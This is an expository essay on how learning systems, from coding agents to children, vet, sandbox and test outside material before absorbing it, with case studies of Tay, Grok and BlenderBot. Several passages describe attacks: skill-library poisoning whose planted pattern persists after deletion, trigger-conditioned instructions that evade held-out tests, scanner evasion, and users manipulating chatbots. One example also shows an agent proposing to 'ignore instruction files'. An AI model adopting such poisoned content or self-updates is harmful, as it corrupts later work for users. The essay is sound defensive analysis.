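# How learning systems vet, confine and test outside code and content before absorbing it

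## How outside code and content change a learning system, and where a gate can stand

A learning system is any system, human or machine, whose later behaviour changes with what it takes in. Much of its ability comes from material it did not make. Children copy the adults around them, companies train language models on text from the web, and software agents load instructions and programs that strangers wrote. Faulty or hostile material can come in the same way, so people add gates, which are decision points that admit, refuse, limit or delay material before it can change the system. A gate will also keep out or delay some material that would have taught the system something useful.

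One example of outside content is AGENTS.md, a text file that software projects keep in their top folder to guide coding agents. These agents are programs that use a large language model to read, edit and test code for a developer. The file gives practical advice, such as which command runs the tests and which style to follow, and it comes with the project when someone downloads it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file, and the files in the paper's own test set averaged 641 words. Some agents load the file automatically at the start of every session, so a developer can admit it without reading it.

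### What lasts after the session

Suppose the file contains the line "run the full test suite before every commit" (a commit is a saved change to the project). An agent opens the project, follows the line, finishes the job and shuts down. The line affected that job but left the agent unchanged, so the agent did not absorb it. Absorbing material means taking it in so that it affects behaviour after the encounter that brought it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same boundary. It treats a repair as a change to the program being repaired. To count as a change to the agent, something must persist and then shape later work, so storage alone is not enough.

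Material that an agent only reads can still do damage. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) that text in an agent's working context can trigger an irreversible action within a single call to the model. A gate on learning doesn't prevent this, so the agent needs separate limits on what it may do.

The line about the test suite can also end up in a carrier, a place where absorbed material persists. The three carriers are installed skills and code, stored memory, and model weights (the numbers set in training that determine a language model's output).

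Installation is the simplest case. An installed file stays on the disk, and the agent loads it again in each session. Skills work the same way. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with program files, that an agent loads to do a kind of task, and people now share skills through public registries. The file influences the agent for as long as it exists, and its owner can read it and delete it.

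Memory is harder to clean. An agent with long-term memory may write itself a note, "this user wants the full test suite before every commit", and the note then follows the user into projects where the advice makes no sense. Chen and colleagues describe how this happens without any attacker: an agent summarises several notes about one project, the summary drops the project's name, and a local preference becomes a general one. Deleting the original file leaves the note in place. Someone has to know that the note exists and where it came from, which calls for provenance, a record of where an item came from and what the system derived from it. (Permission to store such a note is also a different thing from permission to let it steer later actions.)

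If a developer trains a later model on public projects, or on logs of the agent's sessions, the line becomes one of a great many tiny influences on the weights, and nobody can find it by inspecting them. The reliable remedies are to train again without the line or to return to an earlier saved model, which also lacks everything learned since. Zhou and colleagues point out that, in general, a lesson becomes harder to attribute or reverse the deeper it goes into the agent.

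That ordering is a tendency, and the influence of readable files can also be hard to remove. Chen and colleagues describe an attack study, EVOMAL, in which experimenters planted eight malicious skills in an agent's library. Agents retrieved the skills, imitated them in new ones, and later used those imitations as templates. The experimenters then removed the eight originals. At the fifth round, agents using Qwen3 were still writing and storing skills with the planted pattern in 68% of tasks, and those using Gemma4 in 29.4%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, the rate fell back to the baseline at once. The result depended heavily on the model and comes from one protocol in which new skills steadily replaced old ones, but it shows that deleting a bad file does not always end its influence.

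### The update loop and the three controls

Chen and colleagues write the process by which an agent changes itself as a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

Aₜ → act (τₜ) → feedback (fₜ) → propose (Δₜ) → select (δₜ, or nothing) → commit → Aₜ₊₁

Aₜ is everything about the agent that persists at step t: its weights, memory, skills and working routines. The agent acts on a task and leaves a trace τₜ, the record of what it did and what happened. It then receives feedback fₜ, such as a failed test or a user complaint. The agent uses the trace and feedback to propose a set of candidate changes, Δₜ, and selects one of them, δₜ, or none. Committing the selected change produces the next version of the agent, Aₜ₊₁. If the agent selects none, Aₜ₊₁ is the same as Aₜ.

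With the instruction file, one turn of the loop might begin with the agent running the full test suite as instructed. The suite takes twenty minutes, and the user complains. The agent proposes two notes to itself, "run only the tests that touch the changed code" and "ignore instruction files", and keeps one. Either would have answered the complaint, but the second would be a bad habit to carry into every other project. When selecting changes, Chen and colleagues therefore separate evidence that a change is useful from authority to reuse it more widely. Success on one task is evidence that the change is useful, but does little to justify wider reuse.

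Three kinds of control can be added to this loop. Vetting means judging the material or its source before admitting it. It happens before the proposal step, before the agent can draw lessons from the material. For example, a developer vets AGENTS.md by reading it, checking who wrote it and scanning the scripts that came with it.

A sandbox confines the acting step by running the program in an isolated environment with restricted access to files, network and other resources. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two coding agents on real projects, using a machine with locked outbound network access and no route to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Khatri also removed the credentials, disabled the commands for committing and publishing code, and pruned the later project history so that the agents could not look up the answers. Such a sandbox limits what can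 happen during the run but not what the agent learns from it, because the trace and the feedback leave the sandbox and feed into the next proposal.

An update gate is a test just before the commit that the changed system, or a candidate change, must pass before the change takes effect. *MemSkill* (2026) describes a similar check that runs after the change is made. Its system saves a snapshot of its skill collection after each round of changes, and if the new collection performs worse than the best one so far, the system returns to the best one. This is a rollback, which undoes an admitted change by deleting an item or restoring an earlier saved state. Testing a change after making it is less acceptable in an agent that is already in use, such as one handling someone's email, than it is in training.

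Where a control sits also determines how often it must run. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that in a continuously learning system, service and learning overlap, so a hostile conversation during ordinary use becomes material for the next proposal. Vetting files only once, at download, would miss that conversation. Zhou and colleagues note that early adoption relies on fresh but incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader checks but delays the benefit.

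### Two errors and a rule for admission

A gate can err by admitting harmful items or by refusing useful ones. Its recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags or refuses. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own stored skills, describes a case where both refusing and accepting an update are risky. When a rule in the environment changes, refusing the update may leave the agent with an obsolete rule, and accepting it may damage abilities that are still valid.

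In learning theory, an older form of this trade-off is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) write in *The stability-plasticity dilemma* that in natural and artificial neural systems, too much plasticity causes new learning to constantly erase the old, while too much stability prevents new learning. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds the same tension in agents that adapt through stored notes and skills without changing their weights.

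The trade-off worsens over a long run of updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that must judge an endless series of changes. The probabilities of accepting a dangerous change must add up to a finite total, while the probabilities of accepting a good one must add up without limit. A gate that wrongly accepts a fixed 0.1% of dangerous changes fails the first condition because the total keeps growing. To meet that condition, the gate has to keep getting stricter, and it may then stop accepting good changes as well. The paper proves that in some circumstances no gate can meet both conditions. Real systems do not run forever, so the result is more a warning that the trade-off worsens over time than a forecast that a particular gate will fail.

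For a single item the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the probability that the item is harmful, B the benefit if it is harmless, and H the loss if it is harmful. Refusing the item yields zero. Admitting it yields, on average,

(1 − p)B − pH.

This is positive when pH is less than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p < B/(B + H).

If B is 1 and H is 99, the limit is 1/100, so an item with a 2% chance of harm should stay out even though it is 98% likely to help.

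The rule comes from medicine. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised a version for treatment under uncertainty, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate in *The threshold model revisited*. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two rules are the same if "the item is harmless" replaces "the patient is sick". Djulbegovic and colleagues also stress that the probability and the stakes must be independent of each other, which applies here too. Someone who has already raised p because an item looks dangerous should not raise H for the same reason.

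H does depend on the carrier. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad instruction does 9 units of harm in a file that the owner can delete the same day, 99 in memory, and 999 in the weights. With B still at 1, the limits are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so the same file could be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. Dependable rollback also lowers H, so a system that has it can admit more.

### When vetting is worth its cost

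Vetting changes the estimate of p, not the item itself, so it is worth doing only if the new estimate can fall on the other side of the limit. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the US National Academies, gives a medical example. A patient with typical angina has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would still treat at 76%, so the test does not affect the decision.

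The chapter's formulas apply directly to a scanner for outside files. We assume 90% recall, a 10% false alarm rate, and the 1% limit from above.

| Chance of harm before the scan | If flagged | If passed | What the rule advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.006% | Admit in both cases |
| 5% | 32% | 0.58% | Admit only if passed |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | Refuse in both cases |

The scan changes the decision only in the middle row. With these rates, it can do so only if p starts between roughly 0.11% and 8.3%, and any charge for scanning narrows that range. Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar pair of limits, which also account for the risks of the test itself, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

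The middle row also shows how much learning the gate prevents. Of 1,000 items, 50 are harmful and 950 harmless. Without a scan, the rule refuses them all and the system gains nothing. With a scan, the gate admits 855 harmless items and 5 harmful ones, and turns away the other 95 harmless items. The net gain is 855 − (5 × 99) = 360 units, so the scan is worth at most 0.36 units per item.

Those 5 harmful items are 10% of all the harmful items, but only 0.58% of everything admitted. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a gate for model updates and tests it on clinical data, measures the second kind of share, the proportion of accepted updates that are false improvements. That share affects users of the system, and it rises when more bad items arrive, even if the gate works as before.

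### Hostile, wrong and unsuited material

So far "harmful" has covered several kinds of item. Some are hostile, meaning that somebody made them to do damage. Others are wrong without any intent to harm, like an instruction file with an outdated command, and others are correct but unsuited to the system that takes them in.

Most ordinary AGENTS.md files seem to be of the unsuited kind. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from an established benchmark. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated themselves lowered it by 0.5% on the benchmark and 2% on the new tasks, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. The agents followed the instructions well and did more exploration and testing,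 which added to the cost.

Khatri's experiment likewise found no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% with it, and Codex passed 58.8% and 56.9%. The experiment had only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, too few to exclude a modest effect. A more informative result than these averages came from a project called opshin, whose file included a warning that the full test suite takes over twenty minutes. With that warning in view, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often (2.44 times per run instead of 3.67) and finished sooner. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, but it fits the idea that an item's suitability depends on the system using it as well as on the item itself.

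A malware scanner would correctly pass every one of these files, and a sandbox would detect no problem, because none of them tries to steal or destroy anything. Finding out that a file adds cost without improving success is the job of an update gate, which has to run the agent with and without the file on held-out tasks, which are test tasks kept apart from those the system learned from.

The same gate can miss a hostile item. An instruction that takes effect only when a certain customer's name appears will do no harm in held-out tasks that never mention the name, so the altered agent will pass. Vetting the source or restricting what the agent can later reach is more likely to help. Hostile authors also make the medical formulas less reliable for scanners. The formulas assume that a test's accuracy stays the same from one case to the next, which is roughly true of many diseases. But an attacker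 can run a public scanner on each draft of a malicious file and publish the one that passes, so a scanner with 90% recall on last year's files may have much lower recall on this year's.

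## What children accept from their culture

Testing outside material is hardest when the harm takes years to appear, as it can with manioc, or cassava, a starchy root. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to poison the people who eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon spend several days making these varieties safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and let the fibre and starch stand before baking them into bread. Each stage lowers the cyanide content, although the cooks don't know the chemistry.

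The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this routine famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints, he imagines a mother who drops the steps that seem pointless to her. She finds a shorter method that still removes the bitter taste, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning. Henrich calls the steps causally opaque, meaning that a person cannot readily infer what each one does or how it depends on the others. A learner who accepted only what she understood would throw out some of the steps that protect her. (Dropping a step is itself a change, and under the admission rule even a small chance of poisoning can outweigh a few saved hours.)

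Henrich considers the objection that one person might easily work out the method alone, and he points to Africa as evidence against it. Portuguese traders took manioc there without the Amazonian routine, and chronic poisoning is still a health problem centuries later. A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, raises the possibility that Tukanoans evolved to clear cyanide better, which would weaken the comparison.

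A stronger objection is that the cooks may follow the steps for benefits they can notice. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the early, laborious steps remove most of the cyanide and have obvious benefits, since the food becomes less bitter and stops making people violently ill. That leaves the final wait of a few days, which removes the last traces, to be explained. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who did most of the original research, told them that the wait gives the bread a sourer flavour and a more bread-like texture, both of which Tukanoans prefer. The cooks may therefore wait because they like the bread better that way. Mercier and Morin concede that this preference could come from growing up with that bread, and they propose a taste test in other cultures to find out.

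Their objection weakens the claim that Tukanoans follow the routine on faith, but Henrich's warning still holds. Taste happens to favour the safe method here, and a cook with different tastes, or less time, would have no sign that the last step mattered. The doctor Hans Rosling described something similar in an African farming community in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, and the routine had worked so well that nobody had heard of a poisoning. After a terrible harvest, hungry farmers sold their processed stock and ate roots straight from the field, and some became paralysed.

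### Useless steps in a puzzle box

If people copy a routine in full when they can't see how it works, they should also copy steps that do nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested this with a box containing a reward. An adult pushed a stick into a hole in the top, where it hit a barrier, and then put the stick through a door at the front to pull out the reward. Only the second action was necessary. The barrier was hidden in an opaque version of the box and visible in a transparent one.

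The subjects were 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. Each saw three demonstrations before the first attempt. Half of each group began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Subjects | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
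| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see inside the box and mostly skipped it when they could. Those that began with the clear box kept skipping the step when they moved to the opaque one. The children copied the step with both boxes, even though the experimenter had told them to get the sticker however they liked and had left the room. Psychologists call this copying of visibly unnecessary actions over-imitation.

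The samples were small, with six chimpanzees in each order. Poking sticks into holes also comes naturally to chimpanzees, so they may have learned where to poke without copying the action. *How not to find over-imitation in animals* (Allen and Andrews, 2024) questions the broader contrast between humans and other animals, and suggests that some of the supposed differences may be differences of degree. Still, the children's behaviour needs an explanation, because children of that age usually understand simple barriers.

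One explanation for why children copy useless steps is that they come to believe the steps work. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, proposed that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as causes of the result. This would usually help children, since many tools have hidden workings. The researchers reasoned that if the belief is real and automatic, instructions and social pressure should not remove it.

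Researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot pointless actions. For example, an experimenter tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, and the child earned praise for saying that the feather was unnecessary. The children then watched the experimenter open unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle objects using both useful and useless actions. They copied the useless actions far more often than a comparison group who had not seen him open the objects performed them, and the children who had done best in training copied just as much as the others.

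Further tests gave children even more reason not to copy. After the experiment had apparently ended, a hurried experimenter asked each child to check whether the toys were back in place. The children copied at about the same rate as before on two of the three objects. They copied less on the third, but still used the useless mechanism four times as often as the comparison group. In another test, 29 children heard a direct warning that the adult might do something "silly and extra" that they should not copy, but copying did not drop significantly.

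Lyons and colleagues found that a physical gap stopped children from copying useless actions. They built an object in two halves and performed the useless action on one half and the useful action on the other. Children often copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves, but without the connector they performed it no more than children who had seen no demonstration. This fits the explanation that children copy useless actions because they mistakenly believe the actions help cause the result, since even infants expect one object to move another only by contact.

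The rival explanation is that children may know a step does nothing and copy it for social reasons, either to follow a norm or to get along with the demonstrator. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects so that children were unlikely to be confused about which actions were necessary. Sixty-two per cent of the children still copied a useless action at least once, and copying increased with age. The children who copied an action also rated it as sillier than did those who had not copied it, which makes it unlikely that they thought it was necessary.

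Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 54 studies in *'Over-imitation'* and concluded that neither explanation is enough alone. In one experiment they describe, children watched two adults open a box, one with useless steps and one without. When one adult left, the children used the method of the adult who remained. In other experiments, children protested when a puppet left out a useless step, and they copied less when the step would destroy something valuable to the experimenter. Even the result with the disconnected halves seems to depend on whether the adult is present, since children in other studies copied physically unconnected actions when the adult stayed to watch.

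People can copy useless actions even without direct social pressure. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor pose as a visitor. Most of the children and adults who watched him copied every useless action, without knowing they were in an experiment. Prior knowledge may matter more than social pressure. In one study that Hoehl and colleagues review, children who had first seen the efficient method mostly ignored the useless steps that a second adult showed them later. Understanding one solution can therefore help children filter the next, but a child meeting a new object has no earlier solution to compare it with.

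### Whom to believe

Children filter what they learn by its source. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris had preschoolers watch two adults name familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. The adults then gave different names to an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds asked the previously accurate speaker for the name and accepted her answer over the other's. Three-year-olds did not reliably do this, but they preferred a speaker who knew the names to one who admitted ignorance. A further experiment extended the result to demonstrations of what an object was for.

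Children seem to give more weight to a person's record of accuracy than to a claim of knowledge. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which five-year-olds watched a video of an adult or a child who claimed either to know a task or not to know it. They copied more useless actions from the adult than from the child, but the claimed knowledge made no significant difference. A poor record does not always stop children from copying someone on a new task. The experimenter who tapped jars with feathers had repeatedly shown that some of his actions were pointless, yet the children copied him on the next object.

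Dan Sperber and six co-authors brought such filters together in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argue that people could not go on benefiting from communication if listeners believed everything, because speakers would then gain too much by deceiving them. Listeners therefore judge the source by whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them, and the content by whether it fits what they already believe. When it doesn't fit, they have to doubt either the claim or their own beliefs. Listeners can be vigilant and still trust a speaker, much as a pedestrian in a crowd keeps an eye on the people around her without suspecting any of them. When a routine is opaque, learners can check little of its content, so they have to rely mostly on their judgement of the source.

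Henrich's *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009) describes another way to judge a source. Someone who says a mushroom is safe may be lying, but if he also eats it, he probably believes what he said. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays, meaning actions that would be a great sacrifice for the speaker if he did not hold the belief he professes. In his mathematical model, learners give more weight to beliefs backed by these displays. A Tukanoan mother who spends hours preparing bread and then feeds it to her own children gives strong evidence that she thinks it is safe.

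These displays are evidence that people sincerely believe a doctrine, but not that it is true. The mother with the shortcut would feed her children the slowly poisonous bread just as willingly. In Henrich's model, displays can also keep a burdensome practice going in a group even when it doesn't benefit the individuals who perform it. Martyrdom, fasting and expensive rituals make a doctrine more convincing to the next generation without testing whether it is correct.

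### How credulous is the child?

Richard Dawkins takes a much darker view of cultural learning in *Viruses of the Mind*, an essay from the early 1990s. A computer virus spreads because computers copy information accurately and follow the instructions in it. Dawkins argues that children's minds have both properties, since children must absorb a language and many customs in a few years and can't check them all. He expects natural selection to have made children credulous, and therefore open to ideas that spread because they contain instructions to spread them, with religion as his main example.

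His evidence is an analogy and some everyday observations: a six-year-old he knows believes that Thomas the Tank Engine exists, crazes spread through schools like infections, and most religious people hold their parents' faith. The last observation is true but doesn't settle the matter, because a vigilant child would also tend to accept her parents' religion. She has good reason to trust them on most subjects and hears few competing claims. The four-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's study did not believe whoever spoke last, even though they were ignorant.

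Hugo Mercier argues in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), a review of laboratory and historical research, that people are not easily persuaded. In experiments on advice, people tend to give others' opinions too little weight relative to their own. Outside the laboratory, he finds that propaganda, advertising, political campaigns and missionary work usually change few minds. Studies of Nazi radio found that antisemitic broadcasts worked mainly in places that were already antisemitic and could backfire elsewhere. Mercier also argues that false beliefs spread mainly because they fit what people already find plausible. Bloodletting, for example, appeared in many unconnected societies, so its popularity did not depend on one persuasive authority.

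Mercier has far better evidence than Dawkins, but most of it concerns adults who already hold opinions and are hearing a stranger's message. Dawkins is writing about a child who has few beliefs to check against and is listening to the people she depends on. The puzzle-box studies come closer to that situation, and they show children copying useless actions from adults they barely know, though an extra poke with a stick has almost no downside. Children copy less when a step would destroy someone's property, which suggests that they become more careful as the stakes rise, at least when they can see the damage. Neither Mercier nor Dawkins can say much about harm that stays hidden for years. Mercier's bloodletting example suggests that people can check the content of a practice and accept it because it feels right, even when it does serious damage.

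### Why copying alone may not help

Copying saves people from testing every root and mushroom themselves, but a population that can copy does not necessarily do better on average than one that cannot. *Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers, 1988) showed this with a simple model.

Suppose everyone starts with a fitness (success in leaving descendants) of 1, and behaviour suited to the current environment adds a benefit b = 1. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour but loses a share c = 0.5 of the benefit in finding it. Her fitness is therefore 1 + b(1 − c) = 1.5, whatever anyone else does.

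A copier pays nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. Between generations the environment changes with probability u = 0.2, and the old behaviour then stops working. Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the chance that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. For that to happen, the environment must have stayed the same and the person she copied must have been right. Individual learners are always right, and earlier copiers were right with probability q, so

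q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq].

Solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

The course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* reproduce Rogers's graph with different values. They give a copier's fitness as 1 + bq, which falls as copiers become common.

| Share of copiers | Chance a copier is right | Copier's fitness | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80% | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.67 | 1.58 |
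| 75% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 29% | 1.29 | 1.31 |

The first copiers leave more descendants than individual learners because nearly everyone they imitate has checked the environment. As their share of the population grows, more of them copy other copiers, whose information may be several changes out of date. Their share stops growing at 75%, when both types have a fitness of 1.5, the same as the average in a population with no copying. Average fitness was higher when half the population copied, but copiers were still doing better than individual learners then, so selection kept increasing their share.

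Anthropologists call this result Rogers's paradox, because humans copy constantly and seem to have prospered by it. The algebra is correct, but the result depends on dividing people into two fixed types, those who learn individually and those who copy. As *Rogers paradox a solution* notes, most animals that can learn individually can also learn from others.

### Copy first, test afterwards

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added a third type, who copies first, checks whether the result is satisfactory, and learns individually only if it isn't. With the numbers above, and a test that is free and always right, a population of such critical learners is easy to work out. Every member of the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so a copy works unless the environment has changed. Eighty per cent of learners therefore receive the full benefit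 of 1 at no cost. The other 20% discover the failure, learn for themselves, and keep 0.5. Average fitness is

1 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 1.9.

A pure copier in that population would have a fitness of 1.8 and an individual learner 1.5, so neither could spread. Enquist and colleagues find more generally that critical learning always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. It resists replacement by either unless copying is highly unreliable, the environment changes very often, or copying costs much more than learning alone. The population now gains from culture because people keep correcting it. (Later models complicate the picture. If people copy only their neighbours, for example, pure copying can sometimes spread even while it lowers average fitness.)

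The gain depends on how well critical learners detect their failures. If they notice only half and keep the rest, the same calculation gives an average fitness of 1.75. If they notice one in five, it is 1.5, no better than having no culture, and at one in ten it is about 1.32. The comparison favors individual learners because it assumes they always find the right answer, but it shows how quickly the gain disappears when failures are hard to see.

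This strategy works for manioc, even though nobody can taste the last of the cyanide. A critical learner would copy the whole routine, find the bread good, and stop there. The mother in Henrich's example gets into trouble because she keeps experimenting with a method that already works, and judges her shortcut by taste. Copying first protects a learner from her own weak tests if the inherited practice is sound, but not if the practice itself poisons people slowly.

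*Evolution of social learning does not explain the origin of human cumulative culture* (2007), by Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda, models a growing stock of behaviours, some useful and some harmful, whereas earlier models followed a single behaviour. In the model, if there is no way to discard harmful behaviours, both kinds accumulate, and natural selection then favours only limited copying.

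In a simplified model, each generation invents one useful practice and one harmful one, and passes on a share r of each kind it already has. The number of each kind then settles at 1/(1 − r). People who pass on 90% of their practices end up with ten useful and ten harmful ones, while better copiers who pass on 99% end up with a hundred of each. If the harm of one practice cancels the benefit of another, copying better brings no net gain.

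If people discard 20% of the harmful practices in each generation, then at 99% copying the harmful stock falls from 100 to about 5, while the useful stock stays at 100. Enquist and Ghirlanda conclude that, with such filtering, culture can be beneficial and accurate copying can evolve. They suggest that the ability to identify and discard harmful practices may have been crucial to the origin of human culture.

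A filter that discards even a small share of useful practices can eventually eliminate most of them. If people also drop 5% of the useful ones in each generation, perhaps because they see no point in letting the starch stand, the useful stock settles at about 17 instead of 100, because later generations can't copy the practices that were dropped. The filter is still worth having, since 17 useful practices and 5 harmful ones are better than a hundred of each.

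## Systems that learn from live users: Tay, GPT-4o, Grok and Cursor

The adults in the puzzle-box studies meant the children no harm. A company that lets a chatbot learn from the public can't assume the same of its users, and it often can't tell which ones are hostile. It still wants their conversations and ratings, because daily users ask for different things than paid testers do.

### Repeating users and learning from them

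Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to the blogger Hobson, Microsoft said Tay drew mainly on public data that its team had anonymised, cleaned and filtered. Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote more material. Microsoft also promised, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Within hours Tay was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline less than a day after launch.

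The main official account is Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by Peter Lee of Microsoft Research. Lee wrote that the team had built filters into Tay and tested it with varied groups of users, but had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group exploited. He did not identify the weakness or explain how the filters worked.

Microsoft had earlier given the press two explanations. In one, which Snopes (2016) quoted, the company attributed the trouble to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In the other, a spokesperson blamed users who had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The second explanation could be true even if Tay had learned nothing from those users.

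Many of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning, because Tay would repeat any text that a user wrote after "repeat after me". But a press report carried by Zeus News also described tweets that nobody had dictated, among the more than 96,000 it said Tay had posted. In an otherwise dull conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

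Tay may have picked that up from users during the day, or it may have clumsily recombined the public text it started with. To find out, Microsoft would have had to compare Tay's answers to the same neutral questions before and after the hostile conversations, and it has not published such a comparison. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that it is also not publicly known whether "repeat after me" was a built-in command or something Tay had learned. Tay is therefore weaker evidence about the dangers of learning from users than its reputation suggests.

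Grok is a clearer case of a chatbot that users influenced without retraining it. It belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and answers posts on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it wrote antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. That day xAI said, in a statement CBS News quoted, that its millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", which made the problem sound like one of training.

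xAI later gave a different explanation, in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It traced the behaviour to an update in the code that runs before the language model. The update, which was "independent of the underlying language model", was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones.

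The programmer Willison (2025) quoted the technical part of the explanation on his blog. The engineers had experimented with Grok's instructions and found three lines responsible. These lines instructed Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok followed the earlier posts when it should have refused.

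If xAI's account is right, the users' posts affected Grok only while it was reading them, and the lasting change was in instructions xAI had added, so vetting user feedback before training would have made no difference. Testing the new instructions on hostile threads before release might have exposed the problem. xAI could fix it by deleting the faulty code, without changing the model's weights.

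### Sorting helpers from trolls

A company that trains on what users provide can try to work out which users to believe. Researchers at Meta studied this in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the results are dated, but they measured the drawbacks of filtering unusually clearly. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the developers would train the model in successive large batches instead of updating it online. A hostile conversation therefore could not change the bot immediately, which left time to filter the data before training.

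Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several filters on simulated users. A small model had to learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 examples, about ten from each user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and the rest were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels.

The filters operated without a list of trolls. The researchers split the examples into several parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others and had it predict the labels in that part. A label that differed from the prediction counted as suspicious, and so did a user with many such labels. The table gives the error rates after training on the examples that passed the filters.

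| Removed from training | Half the users are trolls | All users are helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 4% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 5% |
| All messages from suspicious users | 23% | 6% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious messages from the rest | 12% | 5% |
| Troll data, identified perfectly | 8% | 4% |

A user's record helps because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. But removing users alone worked worse than removing messages, since even a troll who reverses most labels supplies some good ones. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which scored each message as

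α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages),

and removed messages that scored too low. Its error rate was 15% with trolls and 4% with helpers only, so it did slightly less against trolls but cost nothing when there weren't any.

The best filter in the table caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll material. In a set of 200 messages, about 80 would have the wrong label. The filter would remove about 66 of those, along with roughly 57 of the 120 correctly labeled messages, a false alarm rate of nearly half. It was still worth using because the wrong labels did so much damage.

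No filter worked against trolls who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and rose to 28% with the best filter from the table. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to a lack of correctly labelled messages of this kind. The model used to check the labels had learned from the same misleading examples.

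The gain was also much smaller with real users. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's participants as adversarial. They used the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to train a reward model, which predicts whether people will judge a reply to be good. Removing unreliable users raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it on paid workers' labels instead gave an accuracy of 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. One likely reason for the small gain is that people who were abusive in conversation often voted honestly, so there were fewer bad votes to remove.

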